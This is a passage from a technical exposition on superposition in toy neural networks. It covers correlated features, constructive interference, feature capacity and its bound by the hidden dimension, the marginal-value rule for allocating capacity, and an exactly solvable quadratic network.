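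With p = 0.1, the costs are as follows.

| How often the second feature fires when the first does | Antipodal pair | Averaged direction | Drop one |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | 0 | 0.0333 | 0.0308 |
| 10% of the time (independent) | 0.0033 | 0.0308 | 0.0308 |
| 50% of the time | 0.0167 | 0.0208 | 0.0308 |
| 80% of the time | 0.0267 | 0.0133 | 0.0308 |
| Always | 0.0333 | 0.0083 | 0.0308 |

Two features that never fire together can share a dimension, and the network still reproduces both exactly, whatever their importances. When two features always fire together, the averaged direction gives a loss of p/12. The antipodal pair gives p/3, four times as much, because the two features' signals cancel each other.

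The pair and the averaged direction give the same loss when the second feature fires on 4/7 of the inputs that activate the first. The same threshold appears in the equal-importance phase diagram. When features are independent, as they are in that diagram, this fraction is just p, so only very dense features can reach 4/7, but correlated features can reach it at any density.

Averaging is also no longer just a substitute for a bias. Whenever two equally important features fire together more often than chance, averaging them is better than dropping one, whereas for independent features the two options only tied. However, the network then keeps only the features' sum.

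### Correlated sets in trained networks

Elhage and colleagues trained small networks on two kinds of feature sets. In a correlated set, the features were either all active or all zero on each input, though their values when active were independent. In an anticorrelated set, at most one feature could be active at a time.

They first used two sets of two features and two hidden dimensions. Correlated features took perpendicular directions, while anticorrelated features took opposite ones.

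The expected loss from interference explains both results. Suppose that each correlated set is active with probability p, independently of the other. Pairing features from different sets adds a total loss of 2p^2/3, while pairing features within each set adds 2p/3. At p = 0.1, these losses are 0.0067 and 0.0667. The network can therefore represent correlated features in separate dimensions, each shared with a feature from the other set. Features in the same anticorrelated set are never active together, so pairing them adds no loss.

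With three correlated pairs of features, the networks could no longer make the two features in every pair perpendicular in two dimensions. They instead arranged the features in a hexagon, with the members of each pair side by side. The features in each pair overlapped positively, which is the kind of interference that independent features tend to avoid.

When even that took too much space, the two columns of a set merged into their average direction, the set's principal component. In an experiment with three correlated pairs, Elhage and colleagues found no merged pairs below a density of about 0.05. One pair merged at densities between 0.05 and 0.15, two between 0.15 and 0.2, and all three from about 0.25. In the densest range, the network did the same as principal component analysis (PCA), like the linear network described earlier.

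The members of each pair always fired together in this experiment, so density affected only how often different pairs fired at the same time. In the smaller case with two sets, giving each set one averaged direction produces a loss of p/6, which is lower than the loss from pairing features across sets once p exceeds 1/4. The six features had less room, which is consistent with their first merger happening at a lower density.

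Correlated features also tended to get perpendicular directions in a larger network with ten hidden dimensions and two correlated sets of ten features. The features within each set were nearly orthogonal, even though the network stored twice as many features as it had dimensions. Elhage and colleagues call this a "local almost-orthogonal basis". If real networks also have such bases, researchers could use methods such as PCA to study the inputs that activate one set. Superposition otherwise makes these methods hard to justify.

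An overlap in W^T W shows only how badly two features would interfere if they fired together. Costa and Tolooshams (2026), in *Interference Beyond Geometry in Concept Extraction*, combine the overlap with statistics of how the features are used, so their measure distinguishes frequent weak interactions from rare strong ones. They studied sparse autoencoders, networks trained to split a layer's activations into features. The autoencoders with constrained architectures selectively reduced the overlap between features that were active together.

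Correlations also make the arrangement more repeatable. In *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025) trained networks with a narrow linear layer to identify which class had the most evidence in the input. In each of three conditions, they compared 45 pairs of networks trained from different random seeds.

With independent inputs, the arrangement of features varied widely from seed to seed. Coupling the inputs in pairs made paired features perpendicular but left the other angles free to vary. Linking all the inputs around a cycle produced nearly identical arrangements across seeds. Small input changes designed to fool one network also fooled the other 5% of the time with independent inputs, 33% with paired inputs and 98% with the cycle, which is separate evidence that the arrangements had become more alike.

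### When overlap improves the output

*Spectral Superposition* (Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two reasons for features to share dimensions. The first, discussed so far, is that sharing saves space, though it introduces some error. Features such as "marine biology" and "abstract algebra" can reuse the same dimensions because they rarely appear together. The second is that the features are related. The days of the week may share a subspace for this reason, and their arrangement can then carry information about their order.

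Prieto and colleagues show how correlated data can produce the second kind of sharing. Suppose two features always fire together with the same value x. With W = (1/√2, 1/√2), each column has a squared length of one half, so each feature contributes x/2 to its own output. Interference from its partner adds the other x/2, which brings the output to exactly x, so removing the interference would make both outputs worse.

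The same holds in a linear network with many features, if the data vary along no more than m directions. After subtracting averages, the interference on feature i is (1 − ||W_i||^2) x_i, which is the part of the signal that its own column, W_i, does not supply. Prieto and colleagues call this constructive interference. Text only approximately satisfies the limit of m directions, so some error remains, and a ReLU with a negative bias can remove part of it.

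The paper's first test used 12 binary features arranged in a cycle, like the months of a year. Neighbours tended to fire together and opposites rarely did. A rough calculation using the default settings in the paper's appendix gives the rates: each feature fires on about 36% of inputs, neighbours fire together on about 25%, and opposites fire together on about 0.5%.

Prieto and colleagues trained linear and ReLU networks on these data with different numbers of hidden dimensions. With fewer than six dimensions, the ReLU network learned the same circular arrangement as the linear one. With six to ten, it switched to antipodal pairs. At twelve, each feature had its own dimension and the circle disappeared. Six dimensions are just enough to hold twelve features in antipodal pairs, and in a cycle each feature can be paired with one that almost never fires at the same time.

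The larger test used real text from WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia articles. The vocabulary was the 10,000 most frequent words left after removing common words such as prepositions. Each of the about 1.6 million training inputs recorded which of those words appeared in a block of 20 lines or paragraphs. The network was the same ReLU autoencoder as before, with between a few hundred and a thousand hidden dimensions in the main experiments.

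With 200 dimensions, words with related meanings formed clusters. The clusters weakened at 800 dimensions, and adding weight decay brought them back. Storing each word separately and filtering out the interference requires columns of length near 1, so the squared weights, which weight decay penalises, add up to roughly the number of stored words. Projecting the data onto m shared directions requires a total of only m. For 10,000 words and 200 dimensions, the total is 200 instead of about 10,000. Weight decay made antipodal pairs less attractive in the two-feature diagrams, and with correlated data it also favours projecting onto shared directions.

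The months formed a circle both in the word data and in the columns of a network with 1,000 dimensions. No two months were orthogonal, yet a separately trained linear decoder explained 98% of their variance. Shi and colleagues found a 50% limit for linear decoding of an antipodal pair. Correlation removes this limit because the overlap between correlated features provides information about each feature instead of adding noise.

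The word "Beatles" shows how much the network's ability to reproduce one feature can depend on others. When "Beatles" was the only word in the input, the network hardly reproduced it. In real text, the network explained more than half of its variance, because words related to the band raised the output. Interference brought the output closer to the correct value for 81% of the validation inputs containing "Beatles". When the related words appeared without "Beatles", the ReLU and a negative bias suppressed the false signal.

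Frequency still affected how words could be recovered. In a network with 800 dimensions, the 522 most frequent words passed a test for linear recovery at a threshold of 50% of variance, while another 4,073 needed a nonlinear decoder. Groups of words also differed in how large the hidden layer had to be before they separated. As it grew, the months became orthogonal while the first ten Roman numerals still overlapped in an ordered pattern.

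The 2022 results already showed some of this, including merged pairs and positive overlap between correlated features. Prieto and colleagues point out that those experiments used correlations within pairs, where each principal component carried substantial variance, so merging a pair made its two features indistinguishable. In the text data, many words share a smaller set of directions in different proportions, so they can overlap heavily and remain distinct. Overlap then helps reconstruct features, whereas the earlier account treated it mainly as interference to limit.

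This also complicates the division of features into three outcomes. "Beatles" counts as shared because its column is nonzero and overlaps with others, but the network cannot recover it when it fires alone. Words with less than 30% of their variance explained still appeared in meaningful clusters, so a word's placement near related words is weak evidence that a network represents it accurately.

Circles can form even when the inputs are uncorrelated. Prieto and colleagues also trained a network to add numbers that wrap around like hours on a clock, with no correlations between the numbers. The network produced circles because the calculation used sines and cosines.

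The text networks had tied weights and much simpler inputs than a language model, although clusters and a circle of months also appeared in a small transformer. The paper gives no general formula for when constructive interference replaces filtering. For two equally important features in one dimension, the change comes at 4/7 in the comparison above, but with thousands of words it depends on the whole pattern of co-occurrence.

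## Measuring a feature's share of a dimension, and the rule for allocating it

So far we have compared a few arrangements at a time, such as an antipodal pair with a dropped feature. With dozens of features, there are too many to list. Another approach is to treat the hidden layer's m dimensions as a fixed resource and work out how much of it each feature should get.

Elhage and colleagues defined a measure of each feature's share of a dimension and called it feature dimensionality. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues, 2022) calls the same quantity capacity and treats dividing it among features as an optimisation problem.

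### The fraction of a dimension

The capacity of feature i is

C_i = ||W_i||^4 / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)^2

where the sum runs over all features, including i itself. Elhage and colleagues wrote their measure as

D_i = ||W_i||^2 / Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)^2

where Ŵ_i is W_i rescaled to length 1. Multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by ||W_i||^2 gives C_i, so the two are equal.

Taking the j = i term out of the sum shows how capacity depends on overlap:

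C_i = ||W_i||^2 / (||W_i||^2 + s_i)

Here s_i is the measure of sharing from the first section, the sum of the other columns' squared projections onto the direction of W_i. If no other feature overlaps with feature i, s_i is 0 and C_i is 1. The cases below all use columns of length 1.

| Arrangement | Sum in the denominator | Capacity of each feature | Total capacity | Dimensions used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
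| Two perpendicular features | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Antipodal pair | 1 + 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Two features in the same direction | 1 + 1 | 1/2 | 1 | 1 |
| Regular pentagon | 1 + 2(0.095) + 2(0.655) = 2.5 | 2/5 | 2 | 2 |
| Two features 60 degrees apart | 1 + 0.25 | 4/5 | 1.6 | 2 |

In the pentagon, each column is 72 degrees from two of the other columns and 144 degrees from the remaining two. The squared cosines of those angles are 0.095 and 0.655.

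The two features in a pair can have unequal shares of the dimension. If W = (a, −b), their capacities are a^2/(a^2 + b^2) and b^2/(a^2 + b^2). For example, if the squared lengths a^2 and b^2 are 0.9 and 0.3, the first feature gets three quarters of the dimension and the second gets one quarter.

Capacity always lies between 0 and 1, because every term in the denominator is a square and the j = i term equals the numerator. For a column of zero length the formula gives 0/0, and Scherlis and colleagues set the capacity to 0. This is also the limit as a column shrinks to zero in almost any direction, because ||W_i||^2 goes to 0 while s_i stays the same.

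If the features are uncorrelated, with mean 0 and variance 1, capacity C_i is also the squared correlation between x_i and the network's output i before the bias and the ReLU. That output is ||W_i||^2 x_i plus interference. Its covariance with x_i is ||W_i||^2, and its variance is Σ_j (W_i · W_j)^2. Since x_i has variance 1, the squared correlation is ||W_i||^4 / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)^2, which is C_i. Under these conditions, a capacity of 2/5 means that the linear output, once rescaled, accounts for 40% of the feature's variance.

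### Why the total is at most m

Elhage and colleagues observed that the capacities seemed to add up to the number of hidden dimensions when the network packed its features efficiently. Scherlis and colleagues proved that the total can never exceed that number. Ivanov and colleagues give a shorter proof, based on the m-by-m matrix F = WW^T.

The denominator of C_i equals W_i^T F W_i. Assume that the columns of W span all m dimensions, so that F has an inverse, and define

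ℓ_i = W_i^T F^(−1) W_i.

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the squared dot product of two vectors is at most the product of their squared lengths. The vectors F^(1/2) W_i and F^(−1/2) W_i have the dot product ||W_i||^2, so

||W_i||^4 ≤ (W_i^T F W_i)(W_i^T F^(−1) W_i).

Dividing both sides by W_i^T F W_i gives C_i ≤ ℓ_i. The ℓ_i are the diagonal entries of W^T F^(−1) W, so they add up to its trace. Moving W^T to the other end of the product leaves the trace unchanged and gives F^(−1) WW^T, which is the m-by-m identity matrix. Its trace is m, so the capacities add up to at most m. If the columns of W span fewer than m dimensions, a pseudoinverse replaces the inverse, and the capacities add up to at most the number of dimensions they span.

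The total can fall short of the limit. For example, two features 60 degrees apart use two dimensions, but their capacities add up to only 1.6.

### An alternative measure

Statisticians call ℓ_i a leverage score. Scherlis and colleagues suggest the same quantity as an alternative definition of capacity. They derive it differently, by rotating and stretching the hidden space until the columns are spread evenly over all its directions, and then taking the squared length of each rescaled column.

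Leverage scores always add up to the number of dimensions that the columns span. When the ordinary capacities add up to m, the two measures agree for every feature. They differ when the total is less than m, as with the two features 60 degrees apart, which each have a capacity of 0.8 but a leverage score of 1.

The difference comes from the decoder. The toy network has to decode with W^T, which picks up interference between the two features. A freely chosen linear decoder could separate them completely, since two non-parallel directions in a plane are enough to recover two numbers.

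Scherlis and colleagues suspected that the alternative measure was the squared correlation under the best linear decoder, but said they had not checked. This follows from the standard regression formula. For uncorrelated features of variance 1, the covariance between x_i and the hidden vector h is W_i, and the covariance matrix of h is F. The best linear prediction of x_i from h therefore explains a fraction W_i^T F^(−1) W_i of the variance of x_i, which is the leverage score.

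A drawback of the leverage score is that it can jump. If the first column is (1, 0) and the second is (ε, ε), the second feature's leverage score is 1 for every nonzero ε but 0 at ε = 0. Its ordinary capacity, 4ε^2/(1 + 4ε^2), goes to zero smoothly as ε shrinks. Scherlis and colleagues leave open which version will be more useful in realistic models.

### Capacity and eigenspaces

F also shows how the features share space as a group. It scales some directions of the hidden space more than others. The scaling factors are its eigenvalues, and directions with the same eigenvalue form an eigenspace. Relabelling the features rearranges the entries of W^T W but leaves F unchanged, so a group of interacting features is easier to find from F.

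Ivanov and colleagues rewrite capacity as the squared length of W_i divided by an average eigenvalue. The average weights each eigenvalue by the fraction of W_i's squared length that lies in that eigenvalue's eigenspace. They call this distribution of squared length the feature's spectral measure.

Their example has five features in three dimensions. "Rock", "paper" and "scissors" form an equilateral triangle in a plane, while "heads" and "tails" form an antipodal pair on the remaining axis. All columns have length 1. The eigenvalue is 3/2 in the plane and 2 on the axis, so the capacities are 2/3 for each feature in the triangle and 1/2 for each in the pair. The five capacities add up to 3, the number of dimensions.

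The proof above explains why such separate groups form when the total reaches its limit. Each C_i must then equal ℓ_i, and the two sides of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality are equal only if F multiplies W_i by a single number. Every column therefore lies within one eigenspace, and it can overlap only with other columns in that eigenspace. (The regular shapes that form inside these groups need their own explanation.)

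Ivanov and colleagues trained 3,200 copies of the toy network to see whether trained networks reach the limit. Each had 1,024 features of equal importance and sparsity. The hidden layer ranged from 16 to 512 dimensions, and sparsity from 0 to 0.99. Total capacity was close to m throughout, though it fell slightly short in the sparsest runs, where a few features spread over several eigenspaces.

This supports treating m as a budget that training uses up, at least in this network. Because all features were equally important, the sweep does not show how networks divide the budget among unequal features. Ivanov and colleagues also note that they have verified full use of capacity only in toy models.

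### What capacity leaves out

Capacity measures a feature's share of a dimension, not how strongly the network represents the feature. If the columns are (1, 0) and (0, 0.000001), both features have a capacity of 1 because neither overlaps with the other. Yet the network multiplies the second feature by 10^(−12) before outputting it, so in practice it ignores that feature. Multiplying all of W by one millionth would also leave every capacity unchanged, but it would reduce the outputs almost to their biases. So a high capacity shows that a feature has its own dimension only if the feature's column is also long enough.

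The tiny column has to be orthogonal to all the others. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (Bal, 2026) illustrates the problem with columns (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.000001, 0.000001), and gives the third feature a score of exactly 1. With the definition above, its capacity is about 2 × 10^(−12), because it overlaps with two much longer columns. Bal's formula uses W_i where Elhage and colleagues use the unit vector Ŵ_i, which changes the result for any column whose length isn't 1.

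Checking a feature's length is also important when its score is low. Bal trained networks with 160 equally important features, 20 hidden dimensions and a sparsity of 0.99. Every feature scored about 0.08, below the 0.1 cut-off Bal used to flag features the network might have dropped. But their average squared length was 1.40, so the network had dropped none of them, and each overlapped slightly with many others.

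The formula probably accounts for part of the low score. Bal reports that a unit test requires the tiny column to score 1, which suggests that the code uses the printed version. Multiplying 0.08 by the squared length, 1.40, gives about 0.11 under the usual definition. This raises the total from about 13 to about 18 of the 20 available dimensions.

Capacity also ignores the sign of an overlap. Each feature has a capacity of 1/2 whether the two form an antipodal pair or point the same way, but the ReLU network can separate only the antipodal pair. Shi and colleagues therefore define superposition as requiring both overlapping directions and a single decoder that recovers each feature to within a stated tolerance. They list seven capacity quantities, including C_i, and point out that these measure different resources.

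Correlation between features also makes capacity an unreliable measure of explained variance. In the earlier example of two features that always fire with the same value, W = (1/√2, 1/√2) reproduces both exactly, yet each has a capacity of only 1/2.

Outside toy models, the features are usually unknown, so the larger difficulty is choosing which columns to measure. For this reason, *Feature learning is decoupled from generalization in high capacity neural networks* (2025) concludes that feature dimensionality is useful for measuring superposition but cannot establish the quality of the features.

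### The allocation rule

Many weight matrices have the same capacities. Rotating W, for example, changes none of them. For each set of capacities, Scherlis and colleagues therefore first choose whatever else about W gives the lowest loss. The result is a loss that depends only on the capacities, L(C_1, …, C_n), which they minimise subject to two conditions:

0 ≤ C_i ≤ 1 for every feature

Σ_i C_i ≤ m

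If extra capacity never raises the loss, leaving some unused has no benefit, so we can set the total to m. Any extra capacity for one feature must then come from another.

Let g_i = −∂L/∂C_i be the marginal value of capacity for feature i, which is how fast the loss falls as the feature's capacity C_i increases. Moving a small amount δ of capacity from feature j to feature i changes the loss by about δ(g_j − g_i). At the best allocation, no such move can lower the loss.

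If both features have capacities strictly between 0 and 1, capacity can move from either one to the other. Their marginal values must therefore be equal, or one of these moves would lower the loss. So all shared features have the same marginal value, λ.

A dedicated feature already has a capacity of 1 and can only give some up. Giving some up must not help, so its marginal value is at least λ. An ignored feature can only receive capacity, so its marginal value is at most λ. The complete rule is

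g_i ≤ λ if C_i = 0

g_i = λ if 0 < C_i < 1

g_i ≥ λ if C_i = 1

Scherlis and colleagues reach the same conditions with a Lagrange multiplier, a standard method for minimising a function under a constraint. They add λ(Σ_i C_i − m) to the loss and set the derivative with respect to each C_i to zero, except where C_i has reached 0 or 1. The multiplier λ is the rate at which the best achievable loss would fall as the total budget m grew.

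To illustrate the rule with a made-up loss, suppose that a feature of weight a adds a(1 − C)(2 − C) to the loss when it has capacity C. The marginal value of giving it more capacity is a(3 − 2C), which falls from 3a when the feature is ignored (C = 0) to a when it has its own dimension (C = 1). Suppose also that four features with different weights have to share two dimensions.

| Weight | Marginal value at C = 0 | Marginal value at C = 1 | Best capacity | Marginal value there | Outcome |
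|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 15 | 5 | 1 | 5 | Dedicated |
| 2 | 6 | 2 | 0.75 | 3 | Shared |
| 1.2 | 3.6 | 1.2 | 0.25 | 3 | Shared |
| 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 1.5 | Ignored |

The threshold λ is 3. The first feature gets a whole dimension because its marginal value stays above 3 even then, and the last gets none because its marginal value is below 3 even with no share. The middle two split the second dimension so that their marginal values are equal. The total loss is 3.2, compared with 3.4 if the second feature had that dimension to itself.

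A third dimension would lower the threshold to about 1.4. The second feature would then get its own dimension, and the last two would share the remaining one, with capacities of about 0.91 and 0.09. A feature's capacity therefore depends on its own weight, the other features, and the size of the layer.

The limits of 0 and 1 also explain why many features have a capacity of exactly 0 or 1. Without the upper limit, the first feature in the example would take more than one dimension. Since it cannot, its capacity stays at 1 over a range of weights. Scherlis and colleagues use this to explain why features cluster sharply at 0 and 1 in the work of Elhage and colleagues.

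### Falling and rising marginal value

In the example, each additional bit of capacity was worth less than the one before, which makes sharing possible but does not guarantee it. Each feature's marginal value drops to a third of its starting level, so two features competing for one dimension share it only if their weights differ by less than a factor of three.

Sharing a dimension is no longer the best choice if marginal value rises with capacity, as it does when each feature's contribution to the loss is a(1 − C)(2 + C). Marginal value then rises from a to 3a as C goes from 0 to 1. The features of weight 2 and 1.2 have equal marginal values when they hold 0.25 and 0.75 of the second dimension, but this is the worst way to divide it. Their combined loss is 4.2, compared with 4.0 if the weaker feature has the whole dimension and 2.4 if the stronger one does. The allocation rule is therefore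 a necessary condition for the best allocation, but not a sufficient one.

The same reasoning works for any number of features if the loss is a sum of separate terms, one for each feature, and each term is concave, meaning that its slope keeps decreasing:

1. Take any two features with capacities strictly between 0 and 1, and move capacity from one to the other while keeping their sum fixed.
2. The loss along this path is also concave, so it is lowest at one end of the path, where at least one of the two capacities has reached 0 or 1.
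3. Repeat with the remaining features until at most one fractional capacity is left.
4. Since the total m is a whole number, that last capacity cannot be fractional either.

The network therefore gives m features a dimension each and ignores the rest. Scherlis and colleagues state this all-or-nothing result without requiring the loss to split into separate terms. In general, though, the result also depends on how giving capacity to one feature changes the marginal value of capacity for another. If it greatly increased that value, dividing a dimension between the two could still be best, even though each feature's marginal value rises with its own capacity.

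The phase diagram for two features in one dimension fits this account. With density p, a feature of importance I adds I × v to the loss when it is ignored, I p^2/6 when it is in an antipodal pair, and nothing when it has a dedicated dimension. (As before, v is p/3 − p^2/4, and the pair has unit columns and no bias.) The first half of a dimension therefore reduces the loss by I(v − p^2/6), and the second half reduces it by a further I p^2/6.

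| Density p | Value of the first half, I = 1 | Value of the second half, I = 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0292 | 0.0017 |
| 4/7 | 0.0544 | 0.0544 |
| 0.8 | 0 | 0.1067 |

When features are rare, nearly all of the benefit comes from the first half of a dimension, but at a density of 0.8 all of it comes from the second half. The two halves are equally valuable at a density of 4/7, and above that density the antipodal pair never had the lowest loss.

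The earlier boundary for unequal importances also follows. For I up to 1, sharing is better when the value gained by giving the extra feature its first half of a dimension, I(v − p^2/6), exceeds the value lost by taking the second half from the first feature, p^2/6. These figures cover only capacities of 0, 1/2 and 1, so they do not give the full marginal-value curve for the ReLU network. Scherlis and colleagues obtain full curves from a simpler network with quadratic activations, where the best allocation has an exact formula.

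### What the rule assumes

The derivation does not use the formula for C_i. Scherlis and colleagues point out that any measure of capacity would work if it satisfies two assumptions, one of which is that giving a feature more capacity never increases the loss. They argue for this assumption intuitively in the general case and show that it holds in their quadratic network.

The other assumption is that each allocation within the limits has a weight matrix that produces it. They prove this for C_i for every allocation that adds up to m. The proof uses matrices W with perpendicular rows of length 1, for which C_i is the squared length of column i. Any such W is the top m rows of an n-by-n matrix with the same property. Rotating two columns of the n-by-n matrix into each other moves capacity between those two features and leaves the others unchanged.

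The rule allows a feature to have any fraction of a dimension, but the loss of a given network may make some fractions much better than others. For one member of an antipodal pair to have three quarters of a dimension, the squared length of its column must be three times that of its partner's. But the ReLU network reproduces both features well only if both columns have a length near 1, which favours an even split.

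When features have unequal densities, the loss depends on which features share dimensions as well as on how much capacity each has, as in the earlier example with features A, B and C. Minimising over the rest of W accounts for this in principle, but the loss no longer splits into one term per feature, so a feature's marginal-value curve changes whenever the allocation to the others does.

In an online discussion of the paper, a reader asked whether changing the loss so that marginal value no longer fell would remove polysemantic neurons. The authors replied that rising marginal value favours monosemantic neurons, but that they had no general way to define capacity across different architectures and loss functions. Without such a definition, it isn't clear what a training penalty should act on.

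They thought the marginal values could be calculated one layer at a time if the features were known. The reader then proposed searching for the direction with the most extreme marginal value, which would avoid identifying the features first. One author doubted that this would find real features, because a mixture of several features can have a higher marginal value than any one of them.

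## A quadratic network in which the allocation can be solved exactly

Scherlis and colleagues replaced the ReLU in Elhage and colleagues' model with squaring and changed the task so that they could calculate marginal value at every capacity. The resulting quadratic network has a closed-form solution. Elhage and colleagues had listed as an open question whether any model of superposition has one.

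### Computing one number instead of rebuilding the input

The network has to compute a weighted sum of squares,

y = Σ_i v_i x_i^2

from the n features. It projects the input onto m hidden dimensions, squares each hidden value, adds up the squares and adds a bias:

ỹ = ||Wx||^2 + b

The loss is (ỹ − y)^2, where y and ỹ are single numbers, whereas the earlier network had a separate output for every feature. Errors from different features now add together before squaring, so they can partly cancel on a given input.

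The coefficient v_i, like the loss weight I_i, measures how much feature i matters, but the two affect the loss differently. (v_i is unrelated to the variance v in the earlier formulas.) I_i multiplies the squared error, while v_i is part of the target output. If the network ignores feature i, its error is proportional to v_i and the loss to v_i^2, so doubling v_i quadruples the loss from that feature, while doubling I_i only doubles it. All the v_i are positive because this network can only add squares.

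Gamarnik, Kızıldağ and Zadik had already studied networks of this form in *Stationary Points of Shallow Neural Networks with Quadratic Activation Function* (2019). One reason they give is that squaring is a second-order approximation to other activation functions.

### The expected loss

Write q_i for the squared length of column W_i. Multiplying out the network's output gives

ỹ = Σ_i q_i x_i^2 + Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j) x_i x_j + b.

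Suppose the features are independent, each with mean 0, variance 1 and the same fourth moment k, which is also their kurtosis because of this scaling. Unlike the features in the ReLU experiments, these must take both negative and positive values.

The average error is b + Σ_i (q_i − v_i), and the best bias brings it to zero. Only the variance of the error is left. Since the features are independent and average zero, the terms for different features and different pairs are uncorrelated, so their variances add up. The variance of x_i^2 is k − 1. The variance of x_i x_j is 1, and each pair appears twice in the sum. The expected loss is therefore

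L = (k − 1) Σ_i (q_i − v_i)^2 + 2 Σ_{i≠j} (W_i · W_j)^2.

Scherlis and colleagues interpret the two sums through correlations. The target's covariance with x_i^2 is (k − 1)v_i, and the network's is (k − 1)q_i, so the first sum measures how well the network captures correlations that exist in the data. The network's output also has a covariance of 2 W_i · W_j with the product x_i x_j of two different features, while the target has none. The second sum is the loss from these spurious correlations, which the paper calls "hallucinated".

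Because the overlaps are squared, an antipodal pair and two features pointing the same way have equal losses here, unlike in the ReLU network.

Sparsity makes the spurious correlations less harmful because the product x_i x_j is zero unless both features are active. Before any rescaling, the average square of this product therefore falls in proportion to p^2, while the average of x_i^4 falls only in proportion to p. Scaling the features to variance 1 turns this difference into a larger k.

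### Two features in one dimension

The smallest case already shows why a kurtosis of 3 is special. Let the extra feature have coefficient V and the other have coefficient 1, with a single hidden dimension. The squared overlap of two columns in one dimension is q_1 q_2, so

L = (k − 1)[(q_1 − V)^2 + (q_2 − 1)^2] + 4 q_1 q_2.

The solution that ignores the extra feature has q_1 = 0 and q_2 = 1. Raising q_1 to a small value q lowers the first part of the loss by about 2(k − 1)Vq, while interference adds 4q. Storing a little of the extra feature therefore lowers the loss if V is greater than 2/(k − 1). By the same argument with the roles reversed, the network should keep some of the other feature if V is less than (k − 1)/2.

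Both conditions can hold only if 2/(k − 1) is smaller than (k − 1)/2, which requires k > 3. With k = 18, for example, the features share the dimension whenever V is between 0.12 and 8.5. With k below 3, the loss has no minimum at which both features have nonzero length. Instead, for a range of V around 1, ignoring either feature is a local minimum, since adding a little of the missing feature would raise the loss.

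The extra feature's column grows from zero as V passes the lower threshold, whereas in the restricted phase diagram for the ReLU network, the extra feature's weight jumped from 0 to −1. A short column works for the quadratic task because a small coefficient requires only a small q_i, but reconstructing a feature requires a column of length near 1 however small its loss weight is.

### The marginal value of capacity

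With more features, the overlaps look harder to handle, but capacity absorbs them. By definition, the squared overlaps of column i with all the columns, including itself, add up to q_i^2/C_i. Subtracting the column's own term and substituting the result into the loss gives

L = (k − 1) Σ_i (q_i − v_i)^2 + 2 Σ_i q_i^2 (1/C_i − 1).

An ignored feature has q_i = 0 and contributes nothing to the second sum. Each remaining term involves only one feature, so the loss depends on each feature's capacity and length, not on which other features it overlaps with.

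For a fixed capacity, setting the derivative with respect to q_i to zero gives the best squared length:

q_i = (k − 1) v_i C_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

This is v_i for a dedicated feature and less than v_i for a shared one, so the network shortens the columns of shared features to reduce their interference. Putting the best length back into the loss leaves a function of capacity alone:

L_i(C_i) = 2(k − 1) v_i^2 (1 − C_i) / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)

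It starts at (k − 1)v_i^2 when the network ignores the feature and reaches zero when the feature has its own dimension. Its slope, with the sign reversed, is the marginal value of capacity:

g_i = 2[(k − 1) v_i / ((k − 3)C_i + 2)]^2

Capacity C_i appears only in the denominator, multiplied by k − 3. If k is greater than 3, the denominator grows with capacity, so the marginal value falls. The marginal value rises with capacity if k is less than 3 and stays at 2v_i^2 if k equals 3. The table gives the curve for a feature with coefficient 1 whose values are uniformly distributed when it is active.

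| Density p | Kurtosis k | Marginal value at C = 0 | At C = 1/2 | At C = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8 | 0.32 | 0.65 | 2 |
| 0.6 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.1 | 18 | 144.5 | 6.4 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 180 | 16,020 | 7.8 | 2 |

Raising the importance v_i multiplies the whole curve by the same factor, while kurtosis changes its shape. This separates the effects of importance and sparsity, which the phase diagrams showed together. Importance affects which features get capacity, and sparsity determines whether splitting a dimension between features can be worthwhile.

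The formula for L_i also gives a minimum loss for a layer that is too narrow. A network with m dimensions for n features has a loss of at least (n − m) times the smallest v_i^2 times the smaller of 2 and k − 1. Gamarnik and colleagues had already proved a similar result, that a weight matrix of lower rank cannot bring the loss to zero when the target depends on every input direction. Their lower bound depends on the second and fourth moments of the data and the smallest singular value of the target's weights.

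### What the kurtosis criterion measures

The link between density and kurtosis is simple when a feature has mean zero. Suppose that x is uniform between −a and a with probability p and zero otherwise. Its variance is pa^2/3, which equals 1 when a^2 = 3/p. Its fourth moment is then

k = pa^4/5 = 9/(5p).

This exceeds 3 when p is below 0.6. At densities above 0.6, the best allocation gives each feature of this kind either a whole dimension or none.

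The general formula is k = κ/p, where κ is the kurtosis of the feature's values when it is active. Uniform values have κ = 1.8. If the active values are always +1 or −1 before scaling, κ is 1, and sharing requires a density below 1/3. Gaussian values have κ = 3, so any sparsity is enough. Heavier-tailed values, such as Laplace values with κ = 6, allow sharing even if every feature is active on every input. In this model, kurtosis determines whether features should share dimensions, and sparsity is one way to raise it.

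The ReLU network's threshold for two equally important features was 4/7, or about 0.57. This is not directly comparable to 0.6, because the ReLU calculation used features between 0 and 1. If those features are centred and rescaled to variance 1, their kurtosis crosses 3 at a density of about 0.41. This example shows how much the centring can matter, and Shi and colleagues warn that the moment, the centring and the objective must all be specified before applying the threshold to another model.

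Independence also matters, and zero covariance is not enough. Suppose two features always switch on together, with active values that are independent of each other and symmetric around zero. Their covariance is zero, but the variance of x_i x_j is now 1/p instead of 1, so interference adds more to the loss as the features become rarer. Repeating the one-dimensional calculation for this pair changes the condition for sharing from k > 3 to κ > 3. With uniform active values, the two features should therefore never share a dimension, however rare they are, even though the kurtosis of each feature alone would suggest that they should.

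### The allocation formula

When k is greater than 3, every shared feature has the same marginal value λ, as the general rule requires. Since g_i = 2(q_i/C_i)^2, every shared feature also has the same ratio of squared length to capacity, μ = q_i/C_i, and λ = 2μ^2. Scherlis and colleagues use λ for both quantities, which makes their general rule and their solution look inconsistent, although they are consistent.

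Setting q_i = μC_i in the formula for the best length and solving for capacity gives

C_i = [(k − 1)v_i/μ − 2] / (k − 3),

with any negative result replaced by 0 and any result above 1 replaced by 1. Capacity is thus a straight-line function of the coefficient between two cut-offs. The network ignores feature i if v_i is at most 2μ/(k − 1), and gives it a dedicated dimension if v_i is at least μ. The value of μ follows from the requirement that the capacities add up to m.

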